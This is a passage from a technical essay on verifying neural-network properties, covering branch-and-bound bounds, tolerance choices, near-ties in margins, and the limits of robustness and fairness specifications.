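The third problem is more serious. In the printed algorithm, the new global lower bound is the largest of the old bound and the bounds on the two new pieces. If the two halves have bounds of −0.3 and 0.2, this rule gives 0.2, so the algorithm answers "safe" although the first half has not been proved safe. The correct value is the smallest bound over all unresolved pieces. The paper's appendix describes an update based on all remaining pieces, so the error may be only in the printed algorithm, but anyone reimplementing the method should use the minimum.

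The gap can't close until the upper bound is accurate too. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with radius 0.03, E-Globe's upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for projected gradient descent. On ten handwritten digits with the larger radius of 0.1, its average error was 0.43, so reaching a tolerance of 0.01 would often require further splitting to improve the upper bounds.

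Li, Kazi and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 1 on one hard case that took an exact solver over 2,000 seconds to settle. The speed-up over that solver grew rapidly with ε, but with ε = 1 the search could stop without a verdict. The errors they report suggest that margins on the CIFAR-10 network are typically around 0.5 at radius 0.01, and on such a case the search could stop with bounds of −0.4 and 0.5.

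### Requiring more than zero

Requiring h > ε instead of h > 0 compensates for a tool that may return "verified" despite small violations, as it does for rounding errors.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) apply the same remedy to statements about probabilities, such as the requirement that a hiring network accept disadvantaged applicants at no less than 0.8 times the rate of advantaged ones. Their algorithm splits the input space and adds up the probability of the boxes where the network's decision is certain, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each rate. The algorithm provably finishes unless the final comparison is an exact tie or inputs exactly on the decision boundary have positive probability. For a tie, they suggest replacing "at least 0" with "at least ε". A network that meets the original requirement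 exactly then fails the stricter one by ε, so the search can end.

Requiring ε instead of zero causes the same trouble for a network whose value is exactly ε. Such a value would be an unlucky coincidence, whereas a value of exactly zero can be part of the design, as it is for Lyapunov functions.

A tie at a single input doesn't prevent tight bounds in the probabilistic problem. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 in the two-neuron network, and c makes the margin exactly zero. The verifier still can't settle the box around x = 0, but if that box is w wide, it adds only w/2 to the uncertainty about the probability. The bounds can get as close to 100% as the user likes, but they can't show that h is positive at every input.

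### Treating undecided as unsafe

The simplest policy is to deploy a network only if a tool has proved the property and treat every other answer as a failure. This is always safe with respect to h, but it rejects sound networks such as the one with c = 1.5232. It can also hide why the tool gave no answer. Manino and colleagues found that, in their tests of C code, more than half of the inconclusive answers were timeouts near the 900-second limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. They conclude that many tools reject a large share of the problems. An "unknown" from a rejected problem gives no information about the margin, so a verification log should record whether the tool rejected the problem, ran out of time or reached its tolerance.

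Benchmark scoring often follows the opposite policy. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the annual verification competition treats a case as robust if no tool finds a valid counterexample, even when some tools time out. This is a convention for awarding points, and the resulting label doesn't prove robustness. Troxell and colleagues built networks whose robustness they could prove by hand, and used them to find several numerical tolerance problems and a programming bug in popular verifiers.

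### Halving the tolerance

If the answer is undecided, the user can halve ε and run the search again. Once ε is smaller than |m|, any search that closes the gap settles the property. If m is positive, the final lower bound is at least m − ε, which is positive. If m is negative, the final upper bound is at most m + ε, which is negative. At c = 1.5232, seven halvings reduce ε from 0.001 to 0.0000078, below the margin of 0.0000117, so the eighth run is certain to prove the property, whatever bounds the search uses.

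Halving Charon's δ doesn't give the same guarantee. If the first half of the box contains a tie, every run can stop at a near miss there, however small δ is, and never reach a real violation in the second half. A dReal user can avoid this by checking both h ≤ 0 and the stronger condition h ≤ −2δ, as described earlier. After enough halvings of δ, dReal returns either "unsat" for the weaker condition or "δ-sat" for the stronger one, and that "δ-sat" guarantees a real violation.

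Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013) generalize this idea in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*. They call a statement robust if its truth value stays the same under every sufficiently small change to the functions in it. "Some x between −1 and 1 satisfies sin x = 0" is robustly true, because sine changes sign there and a small shift only moves the solution. "Some x between 1 and 2 satisfies sin x = 1" is true but not robust, because raising the 1 slightly makes it false. A class of statements is quasi-decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer for every robust statement and never gives a wrong answer, though it may run forever on a statement that isn't robust.

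A verification query is the problem of deciding whether some x in the box satisfies h(x) ≤ 0. The margin m is the minimum of h over the box. Changing h by less than |m| everywhere can't change the sign of its minimum, so the query is robust unless m is exactly zero. The theorem of Franek and colleagues covers robust queries for any h with enclosures that tighten as boxes shrink, which includes tanh, sigmoid and sine networks. Their procedure starts with ε = 1 and halves it until a check returns a definite answer. They intend it only as a proof device and don't claim it is efficient.

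Whether the theorem of Franek and colleagues applies also depends on how the problem is formulated. The theorem allows any number of inequalities, but a formula that contains equations must have at least as many equations as variables. Writing h as one nested function meets this condition because it introduces no equations. If each neuron gets its own variable and equation, the theorem no longer applies, because the inputs are variables too and there are then more variables than equations. Franek and colleagues prove that this restriction can't simply be dropped for an algorithm that can use only enclosures of the functions.

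Rerunning with a smaller tolerance ε usually adds little to the total running time when the network has many inputs. With first-order bounds and an interior minimum, the number of boxes near the minimum grows as ε^(−n/2), where n is the number of inputs. With six inputs, each halving of ε multiplies that number by eight, so all the earlier runs together take about a seventh as long as the last one. A program can also keep its boxes and continue from where it stopped.

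The user still can't tell whether the next halving of the tolerance ε will be the last. But each undecided run proves that |m| is at most the current ε, and eventually a smaller bound has no practical meaning. For the two-neuron network, eleven halvings reduce ε to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, the possible rounding error in single precision.

### From a margin to a larger radius

A verified margin can also extend the guarantee to inputs outside the box. Suppose h is at least m on all inputs within radius r, and a change of at most s in every input changes h by at most L·s. Any input slightly outside the box has a closest point inside it. If the distance between them is less than m/L, h is still positive. The property therefore holds for every radius below

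r + m/L,

provided that L is valid on the larger region.

For the two-neuron network with c = 1.53, L = 2 is a valid constant, and the formula extends the interval by 0.0034 on each side. This is far too cautious, since h keeps rising beyond both ends and the property holds for every real x. A better estimate uses only the values of h at the edge of the box, because any path from the box to an outside input crosses the edge. Since h is 0.566 at both ends, this estimate extends the interval by 0.28 on each side. A verifier that has split the box already has separate lower bounds for the boxes along the edge and could use those instead.

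For a classifier, the correct class's lead over another class is the difference between their scores. If each score can change by at most L per unit of distance, the lead can fall by up to 2L per unit.

The same margin can correspond to very different radii. Troxell and colleagues construct deep networks in which every layer shrinks differences between inputs by a fixed factor. With 20 layers that each shrink differences to 90%, and an output layer that doesn't stretch them, the lead changes by at most L = 0.12 per unit of change in the input. A lead of 0.1 at the original image guarantees the label within a radius of 0.82. With L = 1,000, the same lead guarantees it only within a radius of 0.0001. Judging a margin in score units therefore requires some idea of L.

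### A near miss may have no violation nearby

The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because L limits how fast h can fall but doesn't guarantee that it falls. At c = 1.5232, for example, h is only 0.0000117 at x = 0, yet no real x violates the property.

To prove that a violation is close, the user needs a slope. Let g be the length of the gradient at x and L₂ a limit on the curvature. After moving a distance t straight downhill, h is at most

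h(x) − g·t + L₂t²/2.

This reaches zero for some t if g² is at least 2L₂h(x). With h(x) = 0.001, g = 0.5 and L₂ = 1.54, a real violation lies within 0.0021 of x. The violation counts against the property only if it is inside the permitted box. Near an interior minimum, g is close to zero, so the test fails where gradient descent tends to stop.

### How often near-ties occur

No study discussed here measures how the margins of trained networks are distributed at a fixed radius. The closest evidence concerns critical radii. An image's critical radius is the largest change in its pixels for which it provably keeps its label. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated these radii for 12 networks that classify digits. For 11 of them, the data were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a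 bell curve. An older study, *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020), tested whether approximate radii themselves follow a bell curve. The fit was acceptable for 25 networks and failed for 9.

A smooth curve of either shape implies that few images have a critical radius extremely close to any radius chosen in advance. As an illustration, suppose the radii are log-normal with a median of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and the margin falls by 100 for each unit of radius. If the user checks every image at radius 0.03, the shares of near-ties are roughly:

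| Tolerance | Images with a margin within the tolerance |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | 51% |

So a tolerance of 0.001 would hardly matter for such a network, while the largest tolerance in the E-Globe test could leave half the images undecided. The slope of 100 is an assumption, and a flatter network would have more near-ties.

Later work also supports Gao and colleagues' practical defence of tolerances in dReal. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) says it is unrealistic to expect correctness without any tolerance for error in many physical systems, because they are noisy. It proves that proof search can decide robust safety properties of systems described by differential equations. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) extends completeness to robust reachability for general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches,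 as when a digital controller steers a vehicle.

However, some tasks produce near-ties systematically. Researchers usually find a critical radius by binary search, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, and each step moves the query closer to the radius at which the margin is zero. Starting from the range 0 to 0.1, with the slope assumed above, the margin is within 0.001 of zero after 14 steps. An undecided answer does little harm there, because treating it as unsafe reduces the certified radius by about 0.00001.

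Benchmark designers also create near-ties on purpose. Troxell and colleagues compute the exact critical radius of a small ReLU network and then set the query's radius just below it. Training may also create near-ties unintentionally. Bosman and colleagues found that the critical radii of most networks trained to resist attacks were not log-normally distributed, so the smooth curve in the illustration may not describe them. If such training stops increasing an image's critical radius once it passes a target, many critical radii could lie just above that target, which is also the radius a user is most likely to check. The existing data don't show whether this happens.

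### Outside the box, and the wrong requirement

Even an exact proof with a large margin covers only the inputs in the box. A photograph turned by a few degrees usually differs from the original by far more than r in many pixels, so a robustness proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also covers only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly between networks trained from different random seeds.

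The input box can also be too large. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, point out that properties such as fairness concern the whole input space, and that a naive check includes inputs that never occur in practice. A counterexample among those inputs violates the stated property but may be irrelevant to safety.

Choosing the radius r poses the same difficulty. Bosman and colleagues note that users must fix it in advance, often without knowing what radius is acceptable. If r is too small, the proof doesn't cover changes that will happen. If r is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the network must label some 8s as 3s to meet the requirement.

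A network can also meet a requirement without doing anything useful. One construction by Troxell and colleagues passes each input x through

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β),

which equals t for every x between α and β. All later layers then receive the same numbers whatever the input is, so the label can't change anywhere in the box. The network is provably robust there because it ignores its input.

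Fairness requirements can fail in the same way. Under one common definition, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender, must receive the same decision. Boetius and colleagues observe that a developer can satisfy this trivially by withholding the attribute from the network. The network may still reject far more women than men based on other inputs that correlate with gender, and a verifier would correctly report that the property holds.
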